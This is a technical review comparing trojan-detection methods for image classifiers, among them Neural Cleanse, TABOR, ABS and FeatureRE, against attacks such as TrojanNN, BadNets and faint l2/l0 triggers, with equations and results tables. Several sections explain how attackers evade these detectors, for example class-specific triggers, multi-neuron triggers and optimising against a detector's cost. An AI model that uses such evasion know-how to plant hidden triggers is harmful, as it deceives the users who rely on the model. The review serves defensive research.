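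### Results on the original TrojanNN networks

Wang and colleagues tested two of the face-recognition networks that Liu and colleagues had released, one with the square trigger (Trojan-SQ) and one with the watermark (Trojan-WM). This is better evidence about the published attack than a test with borrowed triggers, because the attackers had retrained these networks using their own method. Wang and colleagues also trained four BadNets networks, each triggered by a white square in the corner.

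Neural Cleanse gave all six trojaned networks an anomaly index above 3. It flagged the correct target in both TrojanNN networks, but also flagged one non-target class in the Trojan-SQ network. The masks it reconstructed were much smaller than the attackers' triggers.

| Network | Size of the attacker's trigger | Size of the reconstructed mask |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| BadNets, road signs | 16 | 14.7 |
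| BadNets, faces from YouTube | 25 | 22.8 |
| BadNets, faces of public figures | 576 | 171 |
| Trojan-SQ | 3,481 | 311 |
| Trojan-WM | 3,598 | 574 |

The original TrojanNN triggers, a square and a watermark, each cover about 7% of the picture. The reconstructed masks cover only 0.6% (square) and 1.1% (watermark), and they differ from the originals in position and appearance. Wang and colleagues write that both masks are at least ten times smaller than the originals, but the watermark's is only about six times smaller.

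Their explanation is that TrojanNN works through internal neurons that many patterns can excite, so retraining makes the network respond to a wider range of triggers than the attacker intended. This is plausible because the attacker's mask fixes the trigger's outline before the search begins, and the most effective pixels may lie outside it. The defender can search the whole picture, so even if the attacker chooses a large, inefficient outline, there may still be a small pattern for the defender to find.

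A reconstructed pattern of this kind is good enough for detection but does not fully reproduce the attacker's trigger. Wang and colleagues measured the average activation of the neurons most involved in each trojan. In the Trojan-SQ network, it was 2.1 on clean pictures, 8.1 with the reconstructed pattern and 17.1 with the real trigger. In the Trojan-WM network, the values were 1.2, 6.9 and 14.0. For the BadNets triggers, the reconstructed pattern produced between 74% and 89% of the real trigger's activation. A defender who wants to filter out or unlearn a TrojanNN trigger therefore has a less accurate copy of it than for a BadNets trigger.

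Two networks are a small sample, but Neural Cleanse also flagged the road-sign networks that Tang and colleagues attacked with the less faithful version of TrojanNN. The pattern it found for the target class did not fully match the real trigger but was much smaller than the patterns it found for clean classes.

Wang and colleagues also tried Liu and colleagues' defence, which looks for a class that receives too many of the network's mistakes, but it consistently failed on their trojaned road-sign network. They argue that a trojan can affect ordinary mistakes unpredictably, so the excess may not appear.

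### What TABOR and DeepInspect change

In *TABOR* (2019), Guo, Wang and colleagues argue that Neural Cleanse almost completely fails when the trigger's size, shape and position vary. They attribute this to the many local minima in a deep network's error. Neural Cleanse's search returns some pattern for every class, whether or not the network has a trojan. In a clean network, an unusually small pattern causes a false alarm. In a trojaned network, the search may settle on a pattern for the wrong class, or on one for the right class that hardly overlaps the real trigger.

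TABOR keeps the mask and the pattern but adds further penalties to the objective, which in outline becomes

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \sum_k \lambda_k R_k(m, \Delta)$$

Each penalty $R_k$ is large for a kind of pattern that an attacker is unlikely to have planted, which leaves fewer irrelevant patterns for the search to find. Guo and colleagues base the penalties partly on methods for explaining a network's decisions and partly on rules of thumb from their own observations. TABOR also replaces mask size with a new measure of how good a candidate trigger is, and runs the outlier test on that measure.

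The extra penalties work only if the real trigger resembles the kind the designers assumed. Guo and colleagues consider only geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner of the picture, and explicitly exclude irregular triggers such as watermarks. They argue that real attackers would choose simple triggers because these succeed more often, but an attacker who has read the paper has a reason to choose something else. Trojan-WM, l2-inv and l-infinity triggers fall outside the intended range, while an l0 trigger may fall inside it if its pixels are close together in a corner.

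DeepInspect, which Chen and colleagues published in 2019, trains an additional model to produce candidate triggers for all classes at once, instead of searching separately for each class as Neural Cleanse and TABOR do. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) draw this contrast in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, where they measured shorter running times with DeepInspect for reconstructing a trigger and removing the trojan.

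| Detector | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | GTSRB, 43 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 385 seconds | 1,865 seconds |
| DeepInspect | 394 seconds | 472 seconds |
| TABOR | 1,123 seconds | 3,530 seconds |

DeepInspect is about four times as fast as Neural Cleanse with 43 classes but no faster with ten. All three methods still assume that only a few classes are targets.

### The l2, l0 and l-infinity triggers against Neural Cleanse

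Li and colleagues tested their faint triggers on an eight-layer road-sign network, with class 28 as the target. They used their own version of Neural Cleanse, rewritten for a different software library. For comparison, they list the original program's result on a BadNets network of the same design.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | ASR | Classes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, square of 4 by 4 pixels | 96.8% | 98.5% | 28, 12 and 2 |
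| l2 norm of 1 | 94.5% | 91.9% | 28 |
| l0 norm of 16 | 96.8% | 95.6% | 28 and 0 |
| l-infinity norm of 0.1 | 96.7% | 98.6% | 28 and 11 |

Neural Cleanse found the true target every time. Its cleanest result was on the l2 trigger, which should have been the hardest case, where it flagged no class other than the target. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the detector works here and attribute this to the short path the trojan creates from every other class to the target.

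Two variants of the attack followed. In one, the trigger worked only on pictures of class 4, making the network label them as class 7. The other planted 43 triggers, one for each class. Both were also tried with the hidden word "Apple" as the trigger.

| Trigger | Class 4 to class 7: classes flagged | All 43 classes: highest index |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | 0, 1 and 2 | 1.80 |
| l0 | 0 and 1 | 1.22 |
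| l-infinity | 0, 1 and 2 | 1.57 |
| Hidden text | 0, 1 and 2 | 1.37 |

Neural Cleanse never identified class 7 as a target because it searches for one small pattern that works on pictures from all the other classes, and the trigger worked only on pictures from class 4. It also flagged nothing when every class had a trojan, because it looks for masks that are unusually small compared with the rest, and all of them were small.

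Neither way of evading detection depends on how the attacker computed the trigger. The hidden text, which uses no neurons or norm penalty, did as well as the other three. A BadNets attacker could use the same two tricks with an ordinary patch, although Li and colleagues didn't include that comparison. Wang and colleagues themselves noted that an attacker might restrict a trigger to certain classes to avoid detection.

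Whether the attack on class 4 counts as an evasion depends on what the defender wants to know. Neural Cleanse flagged all four networks, so a user who rejects any flagged network would have been safe. But it flagged the same two or three classes each time, which suggests these classes have small masks in this kind of network even without a trojan. Li and colleagues don't give the result for a clean network. If it also has small masks for these classes, the alarms are not evidence of the trojan.

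In the experiment on all 43 classes, the average clean accuracy and ASR for the l0 and l-infinity attacks match the figures for the attacks on class 28 alone to every printed digit. That is very unlikely with 43 triggers instead of one, so someone probably copied the numbers from one table to the other. The anomaly indices differ and may still be right.

The paper's abstract also names TABOR as a detector that the attacks can thwart, but the detection experiments use Neural Cleanse. In an early draft, Li and colleagues wrote that both detectors can find the more visible TrojanNN trigger.

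### Why a spread trigger can leave a small mask

If the usual explanation is right, a search for a small patch should find the l0 trigger, which changes only 16 pixels, and miss the l2 trigger. Only the l0 result fits this prediction. In that case, Neural Cleanse found the target and, as Li and colleagues concede, recovered the trigger itself.

One reason may be that Neural Cleanse measures a mask's size by adding up how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, so many faint changes can give the same total as a few complete ones. Suppose an l2 norm of 1 is measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a road-sign picture. Each value then changes by about 4.6 steps out of 255. Brightening a pixel from 100 to 104.6 with a white pattern takes a mask value of $4.6/155$, or about 0.03. Over all 1,024 pixels, this adds up to a mask size of about 30,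 the same as a solid square between five and six pixels wide. A trigger that covers the whole picture can therefore have a mask size almost as small as that of a BadNets patch.

The search can also succeed without finding the attacker's trigger, because any small pattern that sends other pictures to the target class is enough, as happened with the TrojanNN watermark. Li and colleagues report that the patterns Neural Cleanse recovered for their l2 and l-infinity triggers look very different from the real ones, even though it flagged the right class. They conclude, without reporting a test, that these trojans would survive unlearning, in which the defender stamps the recovered pattern on clean pictures and retrains the network to label them correctly.

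### An independent comparison

Zeng and colleagues ran such a test as a baseline for their own repair method. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with the trigger on 20% of the pictures, then had each detector reconstruct a trigger from 5,000 clean pictures and unlearn it. The table gives the ASR, which would be 10% by chance. The Blend trigger is a cartoon picture faintly mixed into the whole image, and the Smooth trigger is a faint pattern designed to leave few traces in the image's frequencies.

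| Trigger | Before repair | Neural Cleanse | DeepInspect | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.3% | 8.8% | 48.5% | 8.1% |
| l0-inv | 100% | 8.8% | 29.1% | 8.2% |
| l2-inv | 100% | 8.1% | 7.8% | 11.6% |
| Trojan-SQ | 99.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 7.1% |
| Trojan-WM | 99.96% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 49.3% |
| Blend | 99.8% | 34.0% | 52.6% | 21.3% |
| Smooth | 99.2% | 46.9% | 61.8% | 45.9% |

Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR to chance level or below for all four inverted triggers, including l2-inv, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that unlearning would fail. DeepInspect did worse on the BadNets patch and the l0 trigger than on the l2 trigger and the watermark, the reverse of what the small-patch explanation predicts. That explanation still has some support, because all three methods had trouble with Blend and Smooth, which both cover the whole picture. Spreading the trigger can evidently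 help an attacker, though it didn't in the case of the l2 trigger.

TABOR failed on the watermark, as its stated limits would suggest, but on GTSRB it lowered the watermark's ASR from 100% to 5.4% and those of l0-inv and l2-inv to below 0.5%. TABOR can therefore sometimes weaken triggers outside the range it was designed for.

These results are for borrowed triggers, so they don't cover a network that an attacker altered after training. The ASR after unlearning is also an indirect measure of detection, because a detector can flag the right class but recover too poor a pattern to repair the network. Zeng and colleagues mark the cases where a method detected no trigger, and there were none among the single-target attacks in the table.

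Further tests with the watermark on CIFAR-10 showed how much depends on the defender's supply of clean pictures.

| Clean pictures | Neural Cleanse | DeepInspect | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.0% | 7.2% | 49.3% |
| 2,500 | 6.5% | 10.1% | 33.4% |
| 500 | 25.7% | 1.1% | 21.9% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 1.1% | 99.7% |

Repair with Neural Cleanse left the trojan intact when it used 100 pictures. A pattern can send those 100 pictures to a class without working on others, so the search is less likely to find the trojan's real shortcut. DeepInspect still removed the trojan, but clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 69.5%.

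Stamping fewer pictures affected Neural Cleanse less than it affected TABOR. When Zeng and colleagues lowered the share of stamped pictures from 20% to 5%, the attack success rate after repair with Neural Cleanse was 5.6%, and at 0.5% it was 12.9%. TABOR found no trigger at either of the lower shares.

They also confirmed the weakness with several targets. When seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes each had their own trigger, Neural Cleanse detected nothing. TABOR reduced the ASR of the l2 trigger to 6.5% but left that of the l0 trigger at 81%. On GTSRB, where seven targets are a minority of the 43 classes, Neural Cleanse reduced the average ASR from 99.4% to 10.9%, although clean accuracy fell to 68.7%.

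### Optimising the pixels without a mask

The search can also be improved. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, trace many of Neural Cleanse's failures to its multiplication of the mask by the pattern. The best value of each depends on the other, which creates local minima where the search gets stuck. The multiplication also tends to leave small mask values across the image, which the defender can't remove without weakening the pattern.

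They illustrate this with a clean CIFAR-10 network and a pattern that makes it classify planes as dogs. Neural Cleanse's pattern changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them slightly, and worked on 66% of the test pictures. The pattern from their own method changed 39 pixels and worked on 83%.

Their method drops the mask and gives each colour value two variables, $b_p$ for brightening and $b_n$ for darkening. The stamped picture is

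$$x' = \operatorname{clip}\Big(x + \tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b_p + 1\big) - \tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b_n + 1\big)\Big)$$

where clip keeps the result within the valid range of brightness. The function $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve that flattens out near −1 on the left and 1 on the right. At $b_p = -3$ the brightening is only 0.6 steps, at 0 it is 127.5, and at 3 it is more than 254. Because the curve is flat at both ends, the search tends to settle on either no change or a complete change, but it can still reverse an earlier choice. A single $\tanh$ covering both directions would put "no change" at its steepest point, where the search is unlikely to stay.

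The penalty on the trigger's size uses a stretched version of the same curve:

$$\sum_{\text{pixels}} \max_c \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tanh\tfrac{b_p}{10} + 1\Big) + \sum_{\text{pixels}} \max_c \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tanh\tfrac{b_n}{10} + 1\Big)$$

The maximum over the colour channels $c$ means that a pixel counts the same whether one of its colours changes or all three. On ImageNet, the triggers were about a hundred times smaller than those from Neural Cleanse. Their ASR was 20% higher on average, and the search was 2.15 times as fast.

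The method isn't necessarily better at finding l2 triggers, because it penalizes faint changes much more heavily than Neural Cleanse does. Brightening a pixel by 4.6 steps requires a $b_p$ of about −2, which adds 0.4 to the penalty. The evenly spread l2 trigger from the earlier calculation would therefore have a penalty of about 410, compared with a mask size of about 30 in Neural Cleanse. Completely changing sixteen pixels would add at most 16, so the method suits an l0 trigger well. It could still flag an l2 trojan by finding a compact pattern that exploits the same shortcut, as Neural Cleanse apparently did.

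Smaller patterns help a detector only if they widen the gap between the target and the other classes. The 39-pixel pattern for planes and dogs came from a network without a trojan, so the improved search also shrinks the masks of classes that no trojan targets. Tao and colleagues tested scanning on 300 clean and trojaned networks from TrojAI, a trojan-detection competition. Their description of the set-up doesn't mention TrojanNN, l2-inv or l0-inv, so the effect of the improved search on these triggers can only be inferred.

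## Detectors that search the network's internal activations

TrojanNN and the l2 and l0 attacks all rely on an anchor neuron to push the network toward the target class. A defender doesn't know the trigger or the neuron, but can set any activation directly and see which class's score rises. Neural Cleanse doesn't use this information because it evaluates a pattern only by the network's final output. Detectors that search the internal activations need fewer clean pictures, and some of them can find triggers that have no fixed pattern of pixels. But they also rely on new assumptions about how a trojan works, which an attacker can try to violate.

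### Raising one neuron at a time

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) named their detector Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), after the medical practice of electrically stimulating parts of the brain. Five of the six authors had also worked on TrojanNN.

ABS runs the network on a clean picture and records every activation. It then sets one neuron to a range of values, holding the others in its layer at their recorded values, and computes the logits for each. ABS sets these values directly, so it doesn't need a picture that produces them.

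Let $Z_{n,c}(v;x)$ be the logit of class $c$ on picture $x$ when neuron $n$ has the activation $v$, and let $Z_c(x)$ be the logit without any interference. The neuron's effect on the class is

$$E_{n,c} = \min_{x}\Big[\max_v Z_{n,c}(v;x) - Z_c(x)\Big]$$

where the minimum covers the clean pictures that don't belong to class $c$. Taking the minimum rules out neurons that help a class only on some pictures, since a trigger should work on all of them. ABS then ranks each neuron by the gap between its largest effect and its second largest.

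Suppose raising one neuron's activation adds at least 7 to the class 3 logit and at least 1 to the class 2 logit on every picture. Its score is the difference, 6. Raising another neuron's activation adds at least 11 to the class 3 logit and at least 10 to the class 1 logit, so its score is only 1. The second neuron has the stronger effect, but it probably detects an ordinary feature that classes 1 and 3 share.

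When neurons replace negative values with zero, each of these curves consists of straight pieces. ABS could compute the curves exactly, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and an exact scan of a ResNet took hours. In practice, ABS samples points on each curve and adds more wherever three neighbouring points don't lie roughly on a line.

### Building a trigger for the suspicious neurons

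A high score doesn't prove that a neuron belongs to a trojan, because there may be no picture that can raise it so far without affecting the rest of the layer. ABS therefore takes the ten highest-ranked neurons and searches for a small pattern that excites each one, by minimising

$$w_1 D(x') - w_2 f_n(x') + w_3 \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}$$

Here $x'$ is the stamped picture, $f_n$ is the activation of the candidate neuron, $m$ is the mask, and $D$ measures how much the other neurons in the layer change. A large extra penalty applies if the mask exceeds a size limit, usually 6% of the picture. A further term keeps the stamped picture similar to the original and matters mainly for triggers such as photo filters. The second term makes this a form of input inversion, so the defender repeats the attacker's search with a different neuron each time.

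Liu and colleagues use a trojaned digit network to show why this step is needed. One ordinary neuron and one trojan neuron had similar curves that made both look suspicious. But no picture raised the ordinary neuron's activation above 1.8, which was too low to affect the answer, while a stamped picture raised the trojan neuron's activation to 10.4.

Finally, ABS stamps the pattern on other clean pictures and measures the share that the network assigns to the suspected class, which is the reconstructed trigger's attack success rate. The ABS paper proposes flagging a network if one neuron's rate is an outlier compared with those of 100 random neurons. The released code instead uses a fixed cut-off of 88%, according to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022).

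### Results on the original TrojanNN networks

The main evaluation covers 177 trojaned networks, including three that the TrojanNN team had released. The table gives the success rate of the best trigger that ABS built for each, and for a clean network of the same kind. The last column shows Liu and colleagues' results with Neural Cleanse.

| TrojanNN network | ABS, trojaned | ABS, clean | Neural Cleanse |
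|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, watermark | 100% | 10% | Unfinished after 96 hours |
| Faces, square | 100% | 10% | Unfinished after 96 hours |
| Age, square | 100% | 38% | Missed |

ABS clearly separated the trojaned networks from the clean ones. It needed about five hours for a face network, nearly all of it spent varying the neurons. Only the age network allows a direct comparison of ABS's accuracy with that of Neural Cleanse, because Neural Cleanse had already flagged the right target in both kinds of face network when its inventors tested it. The age network's trigger covered more than 6% of the picture, and Neural Cleanse also had trouble with triggers of that size elsewhere.

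In the face networks, eight of the ten candidate neurons led to triggers that worked about as well as the best one, even though the attack used a single anchor neuron. Some of the eight may lie on the path from that neuron to the output. Neural Cleanse also recovers much smaller patterns than the ones the TrojanNN attacker planted, and both results suggest that retraining creates more than one way to reach the target class.

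*A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) also tested ABS, using a reimplementation that detected TrojanNN on CIFAR-10 with close to 100% accuracy.

### How large is the advantage over Neural Cleanse?

Liu and colleagues compared ABS with Neural Cleanse mostly on networks they had trojaned by poisoning the training data. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected 7% to 27% of the networks with pixel triggers when it had one clean picture per class, and 60% to 73% when it had the full training set of 50,000 pictures. The paper lists "detection rates" of 98% to 100% for ABS.

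The Neural Cleanse figures are shares of networks, while the ABS figures are average success rates of the reconstructed triggers. ABS probably detected nearly all of the trojaned networks, because the average rate was at least 90% for every combination of network and trigger on CIFAR-10, and no clean network exceeded 80%. But with one picture per class, a CIFAR-10 result is based on at most ten pictures, so a single picture can make the difference between 80% and 90%.

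The clean networks that reached 80% had learned a strong natural feature. ABS built patterns resembling antlers, and the networks labelled almost anything with antlers as a deer. Such a pattern reliably changes the network's answer, although nobody planted it.

Liu and colleagues describe ABS as independent of trigger size, but this holds only if the defender sets the limit on the reconstructed trigger's size high enough. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 6% of the picture, the reconstructed triggers worked on every picture when the real trigger covered 10% of it, but on only 33% of pictures when the real trigger covered 14%. Raising the limit to 14% increased the latter success rate to 85%. Neural Cleanse found every trigger covering up to 4% of the picture, 40% of those covering 6%, and none that were larger.

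Two more experiments suggest how ABS might perform on a downloaded network. In the first, the defender had no clean pictures and computed one for each class from the network itself, using TrojanNN's method for making substitutes. The reconstructed trigger still worked at least 80% of the time on 20 of 23 trojaned networks. In the second, ABS scanned 30 age and gender classifiers from a public collection. For one age classifier, it found a pattern that made the network assign 88% of 1,000 test pictures to the 25–32 age group. The next highest rate among the age classifiers was 57%. Liu and colleagues could not find out whether someone had tampered with this network, so they call it suspicious or at least faulty.

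The ABS experiments did not include l2-inv or l0-inv. The nearest cases tested were two kinds of faint pattern spread over the picture, one of which comes from an adversarial example, a picture altered slightly to fool a network. For networks trojaned with these patterns, ABS built triggers with success rates of at least 90%. However, a review, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), argues that a spread trigger can easily bypass ABS because it may act through a group of neurons. Li and colleagues' attacks choose a single anchor neuron, which should favour ABS. But they retrain the whole network on real pictures, and the retrained network need not keep relying on that neuron.

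### Where the one-neuron assumption fails

ABS depends on one neuron being enough to produce the attacker's answer when its activation is raised. Suppose a trojan instead adds the smaller of two neurons' activations, $a$ and $b$, to the target's logit. A network can compute this as $a - \max(0, a-b)$. If both neurons are at 0 on clean pictures, raising only $a$ to 10 adds $10 - 10 = 0$, and raising only $b$ also adds nothing. Raising both to 10 adds 10. ABS would have to test pairs of neurons, and a layer with 4,096 neurons has more than eight million pairs.

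*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) describes an attack of this kind, in which the network gives the target class only if the picture contains both a yellow triangle and a red square. A later layer could combine the two signals in one neuron that ABS could find, but the attack easily evaded ABS.

TrojanNN normally satisfies the assumption because its attacker picks one neuron. Using more made the original face attack less successful. But an attacker can keep TrojanNN's general method and also optimise against the detector. *A Tale of Evil Twins* did this by adding ABS's cost function to the attacker's objectives for the trigger and the weights. The resulting attack evaded ABS, especially when the trigger was large, probably because a larger trigger gives the attacker more pixels to adjust.

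Liu and colleagues had tried three simpler ways to evade their detector, ABS. One made the activations within a layer more uniform, and the other two limited how far the trigger could change them. All the trojans still had a 100% attack success rate, and ABS found them after the defender increased the number of candidate neurons from 10 to 40. These attacks spread the trojan's effect over more neurons without using ABS's cost function, so they were a weaker test than the one in *A Tale of Evil Twins*.

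ABS also assumes that the trigger works on pictures of every class. When Liu and colleagues planted triggers that each worked on only one class, ABS found nine out of ten. But it also built a pattern that made a clean network classify every test picture of one class as "deer". A search for a pattern that works on only one class is much more likely to succeed in a network without a trojan, so a defender who looks for these triggers has to accept more false alarms.

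### Comparing two ways to change a picture

*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes two detectors that don't examine every neuron. The paper uses "TrojanNet" to mean any trojaned network, not the small add-on module of the same name.

Their first detector needs a few clean pictures of each class. It rests on the idea that if a network contains a shortcut to class $k$, different ways of pushing a picture into that class will tend to use the same shortcut. For each class, the detector runs two searches:

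1. Find one universal pattern that changes the network's answer on pictures from all other classes but not on pictures of class $k$.
2. For each picture from the other classes, find a separate pattern that makes the network assign that picture to class $k$.

The first search minimises

$$\sum_{x \notin k} \max\Big(f_y(\hat{x}) - \max_{t \ne y} f_t(\hat{x}),\, -\tau\Big) + \sum_{x \in k} \max\Big(\max_{t \ne k} f_t(\hat{x}) - f_k(\hat{x}),\, -\tau\Big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

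Here $\hat{x}$ is the stamped picture, $f_t$ is the logit of class $t$, $y$ is the network's original answer and $m$ is the mask. Each term in the first sum is the original answer's logit minus the highest other logit, with a minimum of $-\tau$. If these logits are 5 and 3, the term is 2. If the pattern changes them to 2 and 6 and $\tau$ is 3, the difference is −4 but the term is −3, and raising the other logit further doesn't lower it. The second sum does the reverse for pictures of class $k$, to keep the pattern from changing their classification.

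The detector then compares what the two patterns do inside the network. Let $r$ be the list of activations just before the fully connected layers at the end, $u$ the universal pattern and $s_i$ the one for picture $x_i$. The similarity is

$$v_i = \cos\big(r(\hat{x}_i(u)),\, r(\hat{x}_i(s_i))\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Activations of (8, 1, 0) and (16, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.998 because both patterns mainly excite the first neuron. The cosine of (8, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 9) is only 0.03. The detector flags class $k$ if the median similarity, or another chosen percentile, exceeds a threshold.

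This rule doesn't depend on the size of the pattern, a practical advantage over Neural Cleanse. Wang and colleagues tested it on 85 trojaned and 85 clean networks for CIFAR-10, road signs and a nine-class version of ImageNet.

| Detector and decision rule | Trojaned networks flagged | Clean networks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, fixed threshold of 0.7 | 82 of 85 | 84 of 85 |
| Similarity, outlier test | 74 of 85 | 67 of 85 |
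| Neural Cleanse, outlier test | 48 of 85 | 54 of 85 |

The middle row is the fairer comparison because both detectors use the same kind of outlier test and neither needs a chosen threshold. A defender with a single downloaded network has no known examples from which to choose a threshold such as 0.7. The new detector still does better in this row, but it raises 18 false alarms instead of one.

All the triggers came from data poisoning. They were dots, crosses and triangles on the smaller datasets and a watermark on ImageNet. For the watermark, the new detector with its fixed threshold flagged 14 of 15 trojaned networks, while Neural Cleanse flagged only 4. This watermark is a hand-chosen image, not Trojan-WM. The tests did not include TrojanNN, l2-inv or l0-inv.

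### Starting from noise

The second detector needs no clean pictures at all. It starts with random pictures or plain noise and looks for a small change that excites the neurons as strongly as possible:

$$\max_{m,\delta,w}\; \sum_i w_i\, r_i(\hat{x}) - \lambda \sum_j m_j \qquad \text{with } w_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The pattern is $\delta$, and $w_i$ is the importance of neuron $i$. Wang and colleagues let the search set these weights so that the defender doesn't have to know which neurons matter. The solution tends to concentrate the weight on one neuron. With activations of 2, 9 and 4, equal weights give an average of 5, while putting all the weight on the second neuron gives 9, the highest possible average. The detector therefore relies on a milder form of ABS's assumption, that the most excitable neuron belongs to the trojan.

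After the search, the detector computes how much the logit of each class rose, averaged over $N$ starting pictures:

$$L_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f_k(\hat{x}_i) - f_k(x_i)\big]$$

The detector flags class $k$ if $L_k$ exceeds a threshold. In one trojaned network, the target class's logit rose by at least 600 on each of ten pictures, while no logit in a clean network rose by more than 10. With thresholds between 55 and 400, the detector caught more than 85% of the trojaned networks and classified more than 90% of the clean ones as clean.

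The main test used ten trojaned and ten clean networks and gave an AUC of 0.99, whether the search began with pictures or noise. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Weaker trojans were harder to detect. When the attack success rate was 30%, the AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.82 for the detector that uses clean pictures.

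Wang and colleagues did not run this detector on TrojanNN, l2-inv or l0-inv either. In a ResNet it searches the second-to-last layer, where Li and colleagues choose their anchor neuron, so it seems well suited to their triggers. It may work less well on TrojanNN's face networks, where it would search a layer that the attack left unchanged and so find the same patterns in the original and the trojaned network. Only the logits could then reveal the trojan, and only if one of these patterns happened to excite the anchor neuron.

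### Moving the search into feature space

The detectors described so far all treat the trigger as a fixed pattern of pixels, but some attacks have no such pattern. For example, WaNet warps the picture slightly, and the input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each picture. Although the pixel changes differ from picture to picture, they may still change the network's internal activations in the same way.

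Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), base their detector, FeatureRE, on this idea. They split the network into a first part $A$, which turns the picture into a list of features, and a second part $B$, which turns the features into an answer. By default, the split comes after the last convolutional layer. A trojan then corresponds to the set

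$$H = \{a : m \circ a = m \circ t\}$$

where $a$ is a list of features, the mask $m$ picks out some of them and $t$ gives their values. Geometrically, this set is a hyperplane. If the mask picks only the third of four features and $t$ is 9 there, both (2, 0, 9, 1) and (5, 3, 9, 0) belong to the set, and the network should give the attacker's answer for both. The mask can cover up to 5% of the features, so the detector does not need a single neuron that controls the trojan.

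Feature values have no natural limits, unlike pixels, and an unrestricted search could find combinations that no picture would produce. FeatureRE therefore also trains a small network $F$ that alters pictures, and takes $t$ from the features of the altered pictures:

$$\min_{F,m}\; \ell\big(B((1-m)\circ a + m \circ t),\, y_t\big), \qquad t = \operatorname{mean}\big(m \circ A(F(x))\big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the suspected target class, and $a$ comes from clean pictures. $F$ may alter the pictures only slightly, the masked features must be nearly the same for all altered pictures, and the mask must stay small. FeatureRE flags $y_t$ if the result sends more than 80% of the clean feature lists to that class. It then applies a check called symmetric feature differencing, which Liu's dissertation describes as a way to distinguish the features of injected triggers from natural ones.

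The table shows how many of 20 trojaned CIFAR-10 networks each detector caught, with ten clean pictures per class.

| Trigger | ABS | TABOR | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Photo filter | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| WaNet | 11 | 3 | 18 |
| Input-aware | 3 | 3 | 19 |

On the 20 clean networks in each test, ABS raised no false alarms, FeatureRE raised one and TABOR raised three. ABS did much worse here than in its inventors' tests, where the triggers it built for networks with photo-filter trojans worked at least 90% of the time. Its one-neuron assumption also holds much better for some attacks than others, since ABS caught 18 patch trojans but only three input-aware ones.

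Wang and colleagues tested several other attacks, but not TrojanNN, l2-inv or l0-inv. They argue that a successful trojan always leaves separate features for the trigger in the last convolutional layer, since otherwise the network would confuse the trigger with ordinary content. This reasoning fits a network that learned the trigger from poisoned data. In TrojanNN's face networks, however, the attacker never changed that layer, so it cannot have developed new features for the trigger. FeatureRE could still work if a few existing features are enough to drive the anchor neuron, but this is hard to say without a test. The argument should fit l2 and l0 trojans better, because those attacks retrain the whole network on stamped pictures.

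An attacker who knows about FeatureRE can penalise this separation during training. Doing so lowered FeatureRE's detection accuracy on patch triggers from 98% to 65%, where guessing would score 50%. It also reduced the model's clean accuracy by about seven points, which a user might notice, and the attack's success rate by six points.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, keep the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but let the search choose the space in which to apply them:

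$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\circ\phi(x) + m \circ t\big)$$

The function $\phi$ converts the picture into another representation, and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. If $\phi$ leaves the pixels unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's stamping formula. If $\phi$ separates colour from brightness, a filter that tints every picture the same way becomes a fixed pattern, even though the red, green and blue values change differently in each picture. UNICORN trains two networks to approximate $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ while it searches for the mask and pattern.

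It also requires the trojan's activations to work independently of the rest. The network must still give the target class when the search combines a small part of the activations from a stamped picture with the remaining activations from other, clean pictures. The reconstructed triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.6% across eight attacks. That figure measures how well the triggers work, not how accurately the detector classifies networks. The attacks were a patch, a blended image, a wave pattern, three photo filters, WaNet and an attack that reduces the number of colour levels. They again did not include TrojanNN, l2-inv or l0-inv. The last two would need no special representation, since they add the same pixel values to every picture.

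BTI-DBF first identifies the features that the network needs to classify clean pictures. It then searches for a change to the picture that preserves these features and alters the others. This avoids guessing at the start which features belong to the trojan.

### Generated pictures and unfamiliar inputs

Other recent detectors start the search differently. DISTIL (2025) needs no clean data because it generates candidate triggers with a diffusion model guided by the suspect network. TRODO and CLIP-Inspector (2026) use out-of-distribution inputs, which are pictures unlike those the network learned to classify. TRODO alters these pictures slightly and measures how much more confident the network becomes, on the theory that a trojaned network is easier to push into confident answers about unfamiliar pictures.

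## Detectors that read the weights or learn from many models

Most of the detectors described so far run a search on the suspect network. A defender can instead look for a trace of the trojan in the finished weights, or collect hundreds of networks, some clean and some trojaned, and train a classifier to tell them apart. The defender does not need a theory of how trojans work to train this classifier. But the training set contains only the kinds of trojan the defender knows how to make, so the classifier may miss one planted in a different way.

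### An outlier in the last layer

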